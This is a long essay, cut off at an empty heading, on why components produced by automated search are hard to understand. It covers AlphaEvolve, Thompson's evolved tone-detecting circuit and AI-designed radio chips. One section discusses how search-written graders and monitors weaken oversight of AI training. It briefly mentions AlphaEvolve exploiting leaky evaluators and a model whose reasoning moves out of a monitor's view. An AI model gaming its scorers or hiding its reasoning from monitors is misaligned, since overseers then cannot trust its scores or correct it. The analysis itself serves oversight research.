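# The opacity cost of components found by automated search

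## Search, design and what opacity means

An engineer who designs a part can say what each piece is for, but an automated search returns a part with a score, and the score may be all that anyone knows about it. Engineers now use search to produce circuits, the layouts of neural networks, the rules that train those networks, and the small programs that run the networks on graphics chips. Adrian Thompson was already evolving a tone-detecting circuit on a physical chip in the 1990s.

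Automated search generates many candidate solutions, scores them and keeps the best, without needing a reason why they work. In design, a builder makes a thing from parts whose roles they can state in advance. Most engineering mixes the two, since designers also try things out. Either can produce a component, which is a part of a larger system that someone could swap for another that does the same job. A component's opacity is the degree to which people cannot explain how it produces its behaviour, or predict that behaviour in untested conditions. The opacity cost is what they lose as a result, which may be the ability to predict what the component will do, repair it, reuse it or oversee the whole system.

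### The search loop

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea with a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The task is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming any triangles or four-sided loops. A simple program starts from a random graph and scores it by counting the lines and subtracting a penalty for each forbidden shape. It then adds or removes one line at a time, keeping each change that raises the score, until no such change helps.

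AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system tested on 67 mathematical problems, runs the same loop on computer programs. A large language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far. An evaluator, a piece of code that the user normally supplies, runs each new version and gives it a score. The high-scoring versions become the parents of the next round, and no step requires an explanation of why they scored well.

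The search space is the set of all candidates that a search could return, and it is usually far too large to check in full. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, used the example of a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A blind search of the 100^10 combinations needs about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a burglar can set the dials one by one, at about 50 tries each, or 500 in total. The clicks act like a good objective, which is the score that a search tries to raise (called fitness in evolutionary work). An objective that rewards partial progress makes some otherwise hopeless searches easy. Georgiev and colleagues saw this in a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, where a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of the pairs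 that touched.

*AgenticEvolve* (2026) gives a full example of an objective for a packing task. Each sequence contains 120 items with whole-number sizes from 20 to 100. The items arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin of capacity 150 without moving it later. The evaluator runs the program on 100 hidden sequences, adds up the bins used, and compares the total with a mathematical lower bound on the number needed. If *e* is the fractional excess over that bound, the fitness is 1/(1 + *e*). For example, if the bound is 5,000 bins and the program uses 5,250, *e* is 0.05 and the fitness is about 0.952.

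A search's best score reveals little about what, if anything, the search has discovered. A rise from 0.952 to 0.960, for example, could come from a new idea or from an old one with better numbers in it. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 searches on 16 tasks and labelled every edit the language models made. The models most often changed numerical settings. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to help. About 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines that the same search had deleted earlier.

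The score may also be a proxy for a quantity that is too slow or too hard to measure. Some of the tasks came from programming contests, where a public score stands in for the private tests that decide the ranking. On one contest problem, the search framework OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though its public score had improved. A reversal of that size is hard to dismiss, though Pelleriti and colleagues' failure rates are rough because they rescored only 30 pairings of run and problem.

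Writing a good objective takes skill. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months learning to state problems in a form that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. The longer figure is probably the time needed to learn the skill, and the shorter one the time needed to set up each problem after that. Georgiev and colleagues also improved with practice, and they found that subject experts always got much better results than other users. People therefore put a good deal of understanding into the objective, even when they put little into the component that the search finds.

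### Parts within parts

Simon's paper is better known for its account of why people can understand complicated things. He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions within its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature starts out uneven, after some hours the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

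The heat flow can be written as a table in which entry *r_ij* is the rate at which heat passes from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. The large entries lie in square blocks, one per room, and the entries outside them are zero or small. In any system with such a table, each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the other parts only in aggregate. One thermometer per room is then enough. Simon concluded that we may be largely unable to understand complex systems that lack this structure, because an analyst would have to follow every interaction among the smallest pieces.

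Simon also had a reason to expect modular structure in things that nobody designed. In his example, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts. The first adds parts one at a time, and his unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. The second builds stable subassemblies of ten. If the chance of an interruption at each part is 0.01, an attempt at a whole watch succeeds with probability 0.99^1000, or about 44 times in a million, while an attempt at a ten-part subassembly succeeds with probability 0.99^10, or about nine times in ten. The second watchmaker has to complete 111 assemblies per watch but loses far less work at each interruption, and Simon calculated that the first takes about 4,000 times as long. Trial and error should therefore produce modular things sooner if the intermediate stages have to survive on their own. This condition often doesn't hold in a computer, which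 can store a partial solution safely whether or not it is modular.

Alex Flint's 2020 essay *Search versus design* is less hopeful about what searches produce. Flint describes design as alternating between construction, which is putting pieces together until something works, and factorization, which is regrouping the pieces into units that a person can describe briefly. A good unit has a "helpful story", a description that is simple and accurate enough that relying on it causes no harm or surprise. For example, a programmer can think of a database as rows in tables and ignore what happens in the computer's memory. Engineers shape the unit so that such a story exists. Flint sees search as construction without factorization. Most possible programs are tangled, so a process that selects programs only by their score will most likely return a tangled one.

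A component found by search can still come with a helpful story about what it does as a whole. Flint's example is a network that labels pictures as dogs or cats. Anyone can use it as a building block, even though nobody can break it down into parts that have stories of their own.

Flint argues mostly from general considerations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) offers some direct evidence, which complicates Flint's argument. The paper compares two small neural networks that draw the same image of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolution with no fixed target. The other was trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, to reproduce that exact image. Each network turns a pixel's position into a colour, so the researchers could display what each neuron computes as a picture. The evolved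 network came close to a clean division of labour, while the trained one had the same information scattered in disconnected pieces, with unrelated features tied together.

Search produced both networks, so search alone cannot explain the difference between them. Kumar and colleagues suspect that pursuing a single fixed objective caused it, and they expect evolutionary methods with such an objective to produce similar tangles. They also concede that their domain is a toy, and networks that each draw one picture are weak evidence about large systems.

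A component found by search can be quite transparent, and the search space also affects whether it is. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a search over programs favours simple, structured answers, because many elegant mathematical objects have short descriptions as code. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. The company counts the code's readability among the rule's advantages, since engineers can debug it and predict what it will do.

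### Opaque to whom, and when

Philosophers came to the subject through computer simulations. Many later writers start from a definition in Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at time *t* if X does not know, at *t*, all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes that knowledge impossible. What counts as relevant varies between people, as one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to bother with.

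Opacity in this sense is a relation between a process and a person, and it can end. Humphreys held that a simulation would stop being opaque if mathematicians found an exact solution to the equations that computers now solve by brute calculation. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which applies the definition to AI, adds that the impossibility it describes is practical and depends on limited time, money and computing power. *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* points out that the definition allows for degrees of opacity. A claim that nobody understands a process therefore needs a date, and often an account of the resources available to study it.

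Simulations are opaque mainly because their steps are too many and too fast for anyone to follow. But a component found by search can be small and still resist explanation. An engineer may be able to inspect all thirty elements of a circuit and not know why that arrangement works. What Humphreys later called representational opacity, an idea he applied to neural networks, is closer to this difficulty. As *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains it, the quantities inside a network may not correspond to anything with a clear meaning for the scientists who use it.

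Opacity does not rule out trust. *Grounds for trust* (2019) defends computational reliabilism, the position that people may trust an opaque process if they have good evidence that it is reliable. Flint asks for more, arguing that tests alone are enough only for simple things and that the regulators who approve a new aircraft also want a description of how each subsystem works. How much explanation one should demand surely depends on how much harm a failure could do, which is far greater for an aircraft than for a packing program.

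### Three questions about a found component

A component's specification states what it must do, precisely enough to check a candidate against. Such a statement is easy to write for sorting a list of numbers, but passing tests doesn't establish that a component meets it. Flint imagines a neural network that has learned to sort and passes every test. Any set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, so the tests don't show whether the network can handle longer lists or larger numbers. A proof can settle whether a component meets its specification. AlphaEvolve proposed new solutions to a problem about Kakeya sets, which are sets of points, here in finite number systems, that contain a line in every direction. For one of the simpler constructions, two other AI systems proved a formula for the size of the set and turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

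A component can pass every check without anyone knowing why it works. In the four-dimensional version of the Kakeya problem, the proof happened to provide part of the explanation. It revealed a link to elliptic curves, a well-studied family of equations, and this link explained why the error terms grow at the rate they do. In the "search mode" used by Georgiev and colleagues, however, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a solution, and those programs were hard to interpret. Mathematicians could still study the objects that the programs found.

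A component can impair people's ability to oversee the rest of the system even when they understand the component itself. A new logging routine might be correct, fast and easy to understand, yet record too little for an investigator to reconstruct an accident, because nobody included that need in the specification. But a matrix multiplication routine that is hard to understand may not impair oversight if people can compare its results with those of an ordinary routine.

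When the answers are bad, the costs take several forms:

- Failure outside tested conditions: the sorting network meets a list longer than any in its tests and returns it in the wrong order.
- Difficult repair: in a tangled image generator, an adjustment to hair colour may also change the leaves in the background, to borrow an example from Kumar and colleagues.
- No transferable lesson: a search finds an excellent packing of 11 shapes, and nobody learns a rule for packing 12.
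- Hidden defects: an evaluator checks that a function is positive at a thousand points, and the winning function dips below zero between them.
- Weaker oversight: a more efficient model does more of its reasoning in internal numbers, and a monitor that used to read its written reasoning has less to read.

### The objection from opaque weights

It is unclear why an opaque component should matter much in AI, where the neural network itself is already opaque. A modern network's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers, which are set by gradient descent rather than chosen by engineers. Flint counts gradient descent as a search because the training program computes the objective, works out which small change to the weights would improve it, makes that change and repeats. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that generative AI systems are "grown more than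 they are built" and that nobody knows, at a precise level, why they make the choices they do. Using a formula nobody can explain to update the weights seems to add little to this opacity, and developers would test the finished model in the same way whichever formula they had used.

The objection seems right for some components. If a program found by search computes the same thing as the one it replaces, and people can check that it does, the model is about as opaque as before.

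The objection is weaker for the parts that people use to manage the weights. In Amodei's comparison with growing a plant, people set the high-level conditions that shape the growth. Those conditions are largely training code and graders, the programs or models that score a model's answers during training. After training, monitors track what the model does. Developers can cope with weights they cannot read partly because they can read the training code, graders and monitors. When a model misbehaves, they can look for the reward that encouraged the behaviour, change it and train again. If a search has also written the grader, and nobody can say what it rewards, developers can no longer tell from a high score whether the model has improved or the grader is wrong. Tests of the finished model also rely on graders and monitors, so they help less than the objection implies.

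This reply depends on a component's role, so it gives no reason to object to every component found by search. It also assumes that people understand their current training code and graders, but they understand some of these better than others. For example, people set up the leaky evaluators that AlphaEvolve exploited.

Opinion on the automation of AI research is similarly divided. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025. Some observers described in its report expect automation to impair people's ability to understand and control AI, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Both could be right about different components, so rules for automated researchers would need to distinguish a matrix routine from a grader.

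## A tone-detecting circuit evolved on a real chip

Adrian Thompson's tone detector is small enough to draw on one page, and it worked almost perfectly before anyone could explain how. Thompson and a colleague later analyzed the circuit, so we can compare what people knew about it when the search ended with what they could learn afterwards.

The search ran on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuitry can be rearranged by software. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the chip, a Xilinx XC6216, as a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell takes signals from its four neighbours, combines up to three of them with a simple logical function and passes signals on. Physically, a cell is a small group of transistors that amplify so strongly that the voltage usually ends up at one extreme or the other, so digital designers treat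 it as a gate that outputs either 0 or 1.

### The task and the score

Thompson limited the search to a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's cells. Each cell takes 18 bits to configure, so 1,800 bits define a circuit, and there are 2^1800 (roughly 10^542) possible circuits. No configuration can damage this chip, because its internal connections all run one way and two outputs can never be connected to each other. Thompson therefore didn't need rules about which circuits the search could try.

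The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy for an engineer with a clock signal, or with a resistor and a capacitor to time the input, but Thompson supplied neither. A signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, so the circuit had to produce behaviour about five orders of magnitude slower than the cells' own delays. According to Thompson, many people thought this was impossible.

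To score a circuit, a desktop computer loaded it onto the real chip and played it ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, in random order. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage during each tone, which gave a reading *i_t* for tone *t*. The score was

fitness = 1/10 × | *k*₁ × (sum of *i_t* over the 1 kHz tones) − *k*₂ × (sum of *i_t* over the 10 kHz tones) |

with *k*₁ = 1/30730.746 and *k*₂ = 1/30527.973. In words, a circuit scored well if its average output during one tone differed greatly from its average output during the other. The vertical bars mean that the sign of the difference is irrelevant, so the search could use a high voltage for either tone.

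The two constants differ slightly because Thompson adjusted them by experiment until circuits that merely copied their input to their output scored zero. The integrator gave slightly different readings for copies of the two tones, so with both constants set to 1, these useless circuits earned a positive score and the search got stuck on them. Earlier attempts had instead failed because they checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates 0 from 1, and so gave no credit for small improvements.

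### Five thousand generations

The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. In each generation the best string survived unchanged, and offspring filled the other 49 places. The best string produced, on average, twice as many offspring as the median one. The program spliced two parents' strings together with probability 0.7, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

None of the first 50 circuits showed any ability at the task. The best of them put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit roughly copied its input. By generation 1,100, it held a nearly steady 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz one. That behavior was gone at generation 1,400, when the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. The waveforms became odder over the next thousand generations,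 and Thompson wrote that a digital designer would find them "utterly absurd".

At some point before generation 2,800, the circuits swapped polarity, so that the output was low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz. The last occasional spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson let the search continue to generation 5,000, saw no further change, and took the best circuit of that generation as the final one. Each evaluation took about five seconds, so the 250,000 evaluations account for most of the two to three weeks that the experiment lasted. Thompson was busy with a different project throughout.

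### A strange circuit

The finished circuit was full of feedback loops, in which a cell's output feeds back into its own input. Digital designers allow such loops only under strict timing rules, because otherwise a gate's input may change before its output has settled, and the circuit can no longer be described in 0s and 1s. This circuit had no clock to impose those rules. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands had argued in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, a paper presented in October 1995, that clocks and modules exist largely for the designer's benefit. They make a circuit easy to analyse, and a process that only measures behaviour can do without them.

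Thompson wanted to know which cells the circuit used. Tracing every path that led to the output eliminated about half of the diagram. A program then picked a cell at random, clamped it (fixed its output at 0 or 1) and measured fitness again with a longer, stricter test. If performance was no worse, the cell stayed clamped. This left 32 cells that mattered.

Some of those 32 cells had no connected path to the output, so clamping them should have made no difference. Thompson shaded these cells grey on the diagram. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner had a slight effect, such as a stray pulse or a short delay when the tone changed. The automatic test missed these effects when cells were clamped one at a time, and Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes on end to see them. Clamping a different grey cell, at the bottom right, severely degraded the circuit.

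The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. At about 31°C, near the middle of the range during the search, its output was steadily high for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for those below 1.6 kHz, and both test tones were well outside the band between. Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. The dividing frequencies rose with temperature, and at each extreme the output for one of the two tones was no longer perfectly steady. The circuit worked over the ten-degree range present during the search. Thompson thought it unreasonable to expect more, since the circuit's only time reference was the physical behaviour of its own components.

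The circuit's performance also depended on its location on the chip. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip, the previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and a further 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

### Taking the circuit apart

Three years later, *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (Thompson and Layzell, 1999) reported a long attempt to explain the circuit. Thompson and Layzell confirmed that it performed worse on a second chip of the same model. They also warned that an evolved circuit may have no parts with separate jobs, in which case nobody can explain it in the usual way, by naming each part's function. They therefore asked narrower questions, mainly whether an engineer could rely on the circuit.

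They swept the input slowly from 1 kHz to 10 kHz. Between those frequencies, the output switched rapidly between low and high, with no intermediate voltages, and spent more time high as the frequency rose. Since the output behaved digitally, they thought part of the circuit might too, so they treated every cell as if it were an ordinary logic gate and drew the result as a logic diagram.

The diagram was useful even though the pretence was partly false. Many of the gates were of types, such as AND and OR, whose output can be fixed by a single input. An AND gate with a 0 on one input, for example, always outputs 0. Whenever the circuit's input was high, a cascade of such gates broke every feedback loop in the first two of the circuit's three sections, and all the gates there settled to fixed values within 20 nanoseconds. Only a loop in the last section, which produces the output, could still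 be active. That loop could in principle oscillate for a while, but it was most stable when it settled to a constant value.

Careful measurements at the output then showed that the circuit changed its output only when the input fell from high to low and responded correctly even to a single pulse, neither of which anyone had asked for. It was measuring how long the input had been high, and the length of the low periods had no effect. A 1 kHz square wave is high for 500 microseconds at a time and a 10 kHz wave for 50, and after a pulse of either length the output took the right value within 200 nanoseconds.

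Put together, these two findings looked impossible. The circuit came to rest 20 nanoseconds into a pulse and stayed at rest for the remainder, thousands of times as long. Yet as soon as the pulse ended, the output depended on how long it had lasted. Thompson and Layzell called this astonishing, and they looked for hidden activity in several ways:

- They monitored the chip's power consumption, which rises when internal voltages change. It returned to its resting level during the pulse.
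- They routed internal signals to the chip's outer pins, one at a time. This sometimes disturbed or destroyed the behaviour, but they managed to observe at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still working, and saw no activity during the pulse.
- They suspected that very short spikes might be circulating, too brief to show up at a pin, so they built a spike detector out of two spare cells. It detected nothing.

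The researchers also tried to reproduce the circuit away from the chip. A software simulation failed at the task no matter how they varied the delays and stray capacitances, although it also predicted that the circuit would settle within a few tens of nanoseconds. A version built from separate small chips failed too, even though it copied the FPGA's gate implementation and relative delays. The logic diagram therefore left out some property of the FPGA itself that the circuit needed.

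Thompson and Layzell next examined the circuit's first ancestor that responded to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as where a cell took an input that its function ignored. Since the loops had not changed, their different behavior was further evidence against circulating spikes.

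The final circuit contained similar oscillations, which explained most of how it worked. When a pulse ends, the first section of the circuit starts to oscillate, and the pattern of the first 100 nanoseconds depends on the pulse's length. The other two sections turn that brief difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell understood this stage well enough to simulate it. It depends on the exact signal delays between the sections, and the grey cells all lie on or beside the path of those signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping the grey cells on the chip.

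The researchers never found out how the length of the pulse affects the starting state of the oscillation. They ruled out circuit activity, heating of the chip by its own operation, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. They guessed that some unidentified stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges while the input is high, but could not confirm it.

### A bound without a full explanation

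Popular accounts usually cover only the mystery of how the circuit works. Thompson and Layzell also asked whether it might work for months and then suddenly fail, which matters more to an engineer.

Even simple systems with feedback can behave normally for a long time, then change abruptly without any outside cause, and perhaps never change back. A search cannot easily weed out such circuits, because its tests must be short. Thompson's tests lasted five seconds, so a circuit that failed once an hour would almost always have passed.

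The logic analysis showed that the input forces the circuit into the same logic state every time it goes high, which happens 1,000 times a second for one tone and 10,000 times a second for the other. A long run is therefore a series of very short runs that all start from that state, and the tests covered short runs thoroughly. Thompson and Layzell concluded that long-term misbehaviour was "highly unlikely", although they still could not explain the core of the timing mechanism.

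This argument seems sound, but it has limits. The reset clears the logic state, but some physical trace of the pulse's length survives it. Nobody has explained that trace, so nobody can rule out a slower build-up of the same kind. The reset also requires an input that keeps going high, and it gives no protection if the chip ages or warms up. Thompson and Layzell themselves treated insensitivity to heat, noise and ageing as a separate requirement.

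For critical uses, they also suggested placing a complex circuit inside a simpler one that detects failures and resets it. Engineers can formally verify the simpler circuit. This works better the more engineers know about how the complex circuit can fail, so even partial analysis is useful. In this case, partial analysis restored much of the ability to predict the circuit's behaviour. It helped much less with reuse, because a copy on another chip still worked less well.

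### What the retellings get wrong

The circuit has become a popular story about inscrutable machines, and some details have changed in the retelling. In a comment on Hacker News, rkagerer gives its size as 37 logic gates and calls it more compact than anything a human engineer would design. The figure in the paper is 32 cells. Thompson did think it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need much more silicon, but added that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". Specialists have also got the size wrong. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) write that the circuit used only 100 gates, which is the number of cells the search was allowed to use.

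Thompson suggested electromagnetic coupling or interaction through the power-supply wiring as possible explanations for the unconnected cells' influence, but the same Hacker News comment presents electromagnetic effects as a fact. The later analysis traced the influence to signal delays without identifying the physical coupling. The most important grey cell wasn't isolated, because two live connections passed through it to other cells, although its own output didn't reach any other cell.

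Thompson and Layzell report that the circuit performed worse on a second chip but did not fail completely, so it is also an exaggeration to say that it worked on only one chip in the world. The claim that "nobody knows how it works" was roughly true in 1996, but by 1999 only one physical effect, at the start of an otherwise well-understood chain, remained unexplained.

### The same method on modern chips

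For about two decades, hardly anyone could repeat the experiment, because Xilinx stopped making the XC6200 series and manufacturers began to encrypt or withhold the format of the configuration data. A search needs that format to rewire a chip at this level. Research of this kind resumed after hobbyists and engineers decoded the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

Whitley and colleagues first checked whether supposedly identical iCE40 chips differ. They designed a simple oscillator by hand and loaded it onto four of them. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of almost 6%. A search that scores circuits on one chip can easily produce circuits that depend on differences of that size.

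They then repeated one of Thompson's earlier experiments, which evolved a circuit to pulse at a chosen frequency. The fitness was 1/|*f* − *n*|, where *f* is the target frequency and *n* the number of pulses counted in one second. With 50 circuits and 100 generations, the search reached the maximum score. This formula doesn't require evenly spaced pulses, and the winning circuit's pulses were unevenly spaced. Its measured frequency also varied by up to 100 Hz.

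The winning circuit was more fragile than Thompson's tone detector. Whitley and colleagues copied it to three other chips of the same model. On two of them it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at about 30 kHz, a very different frequency. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. After they refrigerated the chip at 7°C, it gave no proper output for several minutes, until it had warmed up. Circuits evolved on modern chips therefore show the same dependence on a particular device and its surroundings. In March 2021 the team had replicated Thompson's method and its weaknesses but was still working on the tone detector itself, which takes far longer to evolve.

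### Scoring for robustness

Thompson had expected the fragility and proposed a remedy in the 1996 paper. Since the circuit worked over the temperatures it was exposed to during the search, the search should expose candidates to a wider range of conditions. It would use about ten chips from separate batches, hold them at different temperatures, vary the power supply and score each circuit on all the chips. Because the chips could run in parallel, this would not slow the search down. Thompson's earlier *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems* similarly suggests making tolerance of hardware faults part of the task specification.

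Thompson and Layzell (2000) returned to the tone detector with this approach in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*. *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, a set of lecture slides by Silva and Floriano (2009), two students at the University of São Paulo, describes the method. The search tested every candidate on four chips at once. It kept a single circuit, made three random changes to it at each step, and undid them if the result was worse. A clock was now available, and the search could set whether each cell used it.

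The score on chip *c* was

*E_c* = (1/2*T*) × | sum of readings for 1 kHz tones − sum of readings for 10 kHz tones | − *P_c*

where *T* is the number of tones and *P_c* is a penalty for every switch of the output beyond the first during a tone. The circuit's overall fitness was the lowest of its four scores. Taking the lowest is a simple way to stop the search from sacrificing a chip. Suppose that one circuit scores 1, 1, 1 and 0 on the four chips and another scores 0.7 on each. An average would favour the first circuit (0.75 against 0.7), even though it fails completely on one chip, while the lowest score favours the second.

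According to Silva and Floriano, the resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and withstood changes in temperature, but nobody could explain exactly why it worked. If that is right, the new objective fixed the practical failures of the first circuit but did not make the new one any easier to understand.

In *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (2004), Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory let a damaged circuit evolve again in place, at temperatures of up to 280°C, instead of looking for one circuit that works in all conditions. This can restore the function, but it replaces the circuit with a new one, so any analysis of the old circuit may no longer apply.

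### Steering a search towards modules

Another way to get understandable results is to restrict what the search can return. In their review *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley note that evolved circuits are often easier to understand than neural networks when the search may use only feed-forward circuits, in which signals never loop back. This restriction rules out anything like Thompson's circuit, which depends on its loops. Gordon and Bentley also describe pattern classifiers whose designers favoured circuits with short descriptions in order to improve performance on new data. A shorter description should also be easier for a reader to understand.

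Thompson was not surprised that the tone detector lacked modules, since nothing in the experiment favoured them. In two later studies, researchers used simulations to look for conditions that favour modules.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved circuits with four inputs, *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*. One goal was to compute (*x* XOR *y*) AND (*z* XOR *w*), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. With this goal fixed, the search produced circuits that worked but had no clear modules. Kashtan and Alon then switched every 20 generations between this goal and a second one, (*x* XOR *y*) OR (*z* XOR *w*), which combines the same two XOR results differently. The search now produced circuits with a separate module for each XOR, and a few wiring changes could switch a circuit from one goal to the other. Small neural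 networks that had to recognize objects on the left and right of an eight-pixel "retina" gave a similar result. When the goal stopped changing, the modules broke down.

To use the method, someone has to invent a family of goals that share the same subproblems. That requires already knowing how the task divides up, which nobody knew for the tone detector.

Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, needed much less knowledge of the task. They used the retina problem with one fixed goal, which was to report whether there was an object on the left and another on the right. Half the searches selected networks for performance alone. The others also favoured networks with a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all the connections. This cost counted in only about a quarter of the comparisons between networks, so performance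 remained the main criterion.

They measured modularity with a standard score called *Q*. In its simplest form, for a network divided into modules,

*Q* = sum over modules of [ *l_s*/*L* − (*d_s*/2*L*)² ]

where *L* is the total number of connections, *l_s* is the number inside module *s*, and *d_s* is the number of connection ends attached to the module's nodes. The first term is the share of connections that stay inside the module, and the second is the share that chance would put there. Two equal modules with no connections between them give 2 × (1/2 − 1/4), or 0.5. Clune and colleagues used a version of the score for one-way connections.

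| After 25,000 generations, 50 trials each | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity, *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median performance (1 is perfect) | 0.98 | 1.0 |

The networks penalized for connections were more modular and slightly better at the task. They also adapted faster when the researchers changed the goal from "left and right" to "left or right". Kumar and colleagues suspect that a single fixed objective leads to tangled networks. Kashtan and Alon's result supports this, but Clune and colleagues kept the goal fixed and got modules by penalizing connections. A fixed goal may produce tangled networks mainly when connections aren't penalized.

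Both studies used very small networks on problems the researchers knew were divisible, and even then 44% of the trials with a connection cost did not separate left from right. A high *Q* means only that the wiring falls into groups, and somebody still has to work out what each group does.

Thompson's chip shows a problem that neither simulation could reveal. A penalty on connections discourages only the connections it counts, and in a simulation those are the only ones that exist. On the real chip, cells also affected one another in ways the wiring diagram did not show, and the timing depended on a physical effect missing from the diagram. A search on that chip with a penalty for wires might have produced a simpler diagram but a circuit that still relied on the same unexplained physics.

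## Radio chips with layouts generated by AI

Thompson's tone detector relied on a physical effect that was missing from the researchers' diagrams and simulations. Automated search also produced the equally strange-looking metal shapes in some recent radio chips, but ordinary simulators predict their behavior well.

A radio-frequency chip sends and receives the signals in a phone, a car radar or a satellite link. In *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, Sullivan (2025) explains that such a chip combines ordinary electronic circuits with electromagnetic structures, such as antennas, resonators and parts that split or combine signals. Most of these structures are passive pieces of metal, meaning they shape a signal without adding power to it.

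A typical example is the matching network, which converts one impedance, the ratio of voltage to current, into another. It is needed because a transistor delivers its power well only into a particular impedance, while antennas and cables usually have an impedance of 50 ohms. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026) describes a design in which the converted value is 2.2 + *j*6.2 ohms at 40 GHz. The *j* term reflects a shift in timing between voltage and current.

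At 40 GHz the wavelength is only a few millimetres, so the length and shape of a metal strip matter as much as what it connects. Nearby strips also affect each other through their fields. To handle this, designers start from textbook templates and adjust the dimensions, simulating the result after each change. IMS's *AI-Enabled End-to-End RF and RFIC Design*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, argues that there is no reason to think this approach leads to the best designs.

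### A fast predictor and a search

Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton and IIT Madras published a different method in *Nature Communications* in 2024. It is a form of inverse design, in which an engineer specifies the behaviour and a program looks for a layout that produces it. The program divides an area into tiles, each either metal or empty. A grid of 18 by 18 tiles, the size in some of the group's later experiments, allows 2^324 layouts, or about 10^97, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80).

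A simulator can calculate how each layout behaves, but it is too slow to score the huge number of layouts a search needs. The group therefore trained a neural network to predict the behaviour. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the layouts and tested their fitness, as *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* explains.

Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design*, give the details of a similar method. They used it to make a low-pass filter, which lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones:

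1. They generated 100,000 random layouts on a 13 by 13 grid, simulated them all, and expanded the set to 400,000 by rotating and mirroring the layouts.
2. They trained a network to predict each layout's scattering parameters. These numbers describe how much of a wave entering at one port reflects back and how much comes out at the other, along with the shift in timing. The network predicts three of them at 19 frequencies. Each has two parts, so its output is 114 numbers. Training took eight hours on one graphics card.
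3. A genetic algorithm searched for a layout whose predicted parameters matched the target.
4. They built the resulting filter and measured it.

The predictor in *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) takes less than a millisecond per layout, so a search could score 100,000 candidates in under two minutes. If a full simulation took three minutes, a plausible time, simulating them all on one machine would take about seven months. The training set also requires tens of thousands of simulations, but engineers run these simulations once and can reuse the predictor for many designs.

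### Design times and performance

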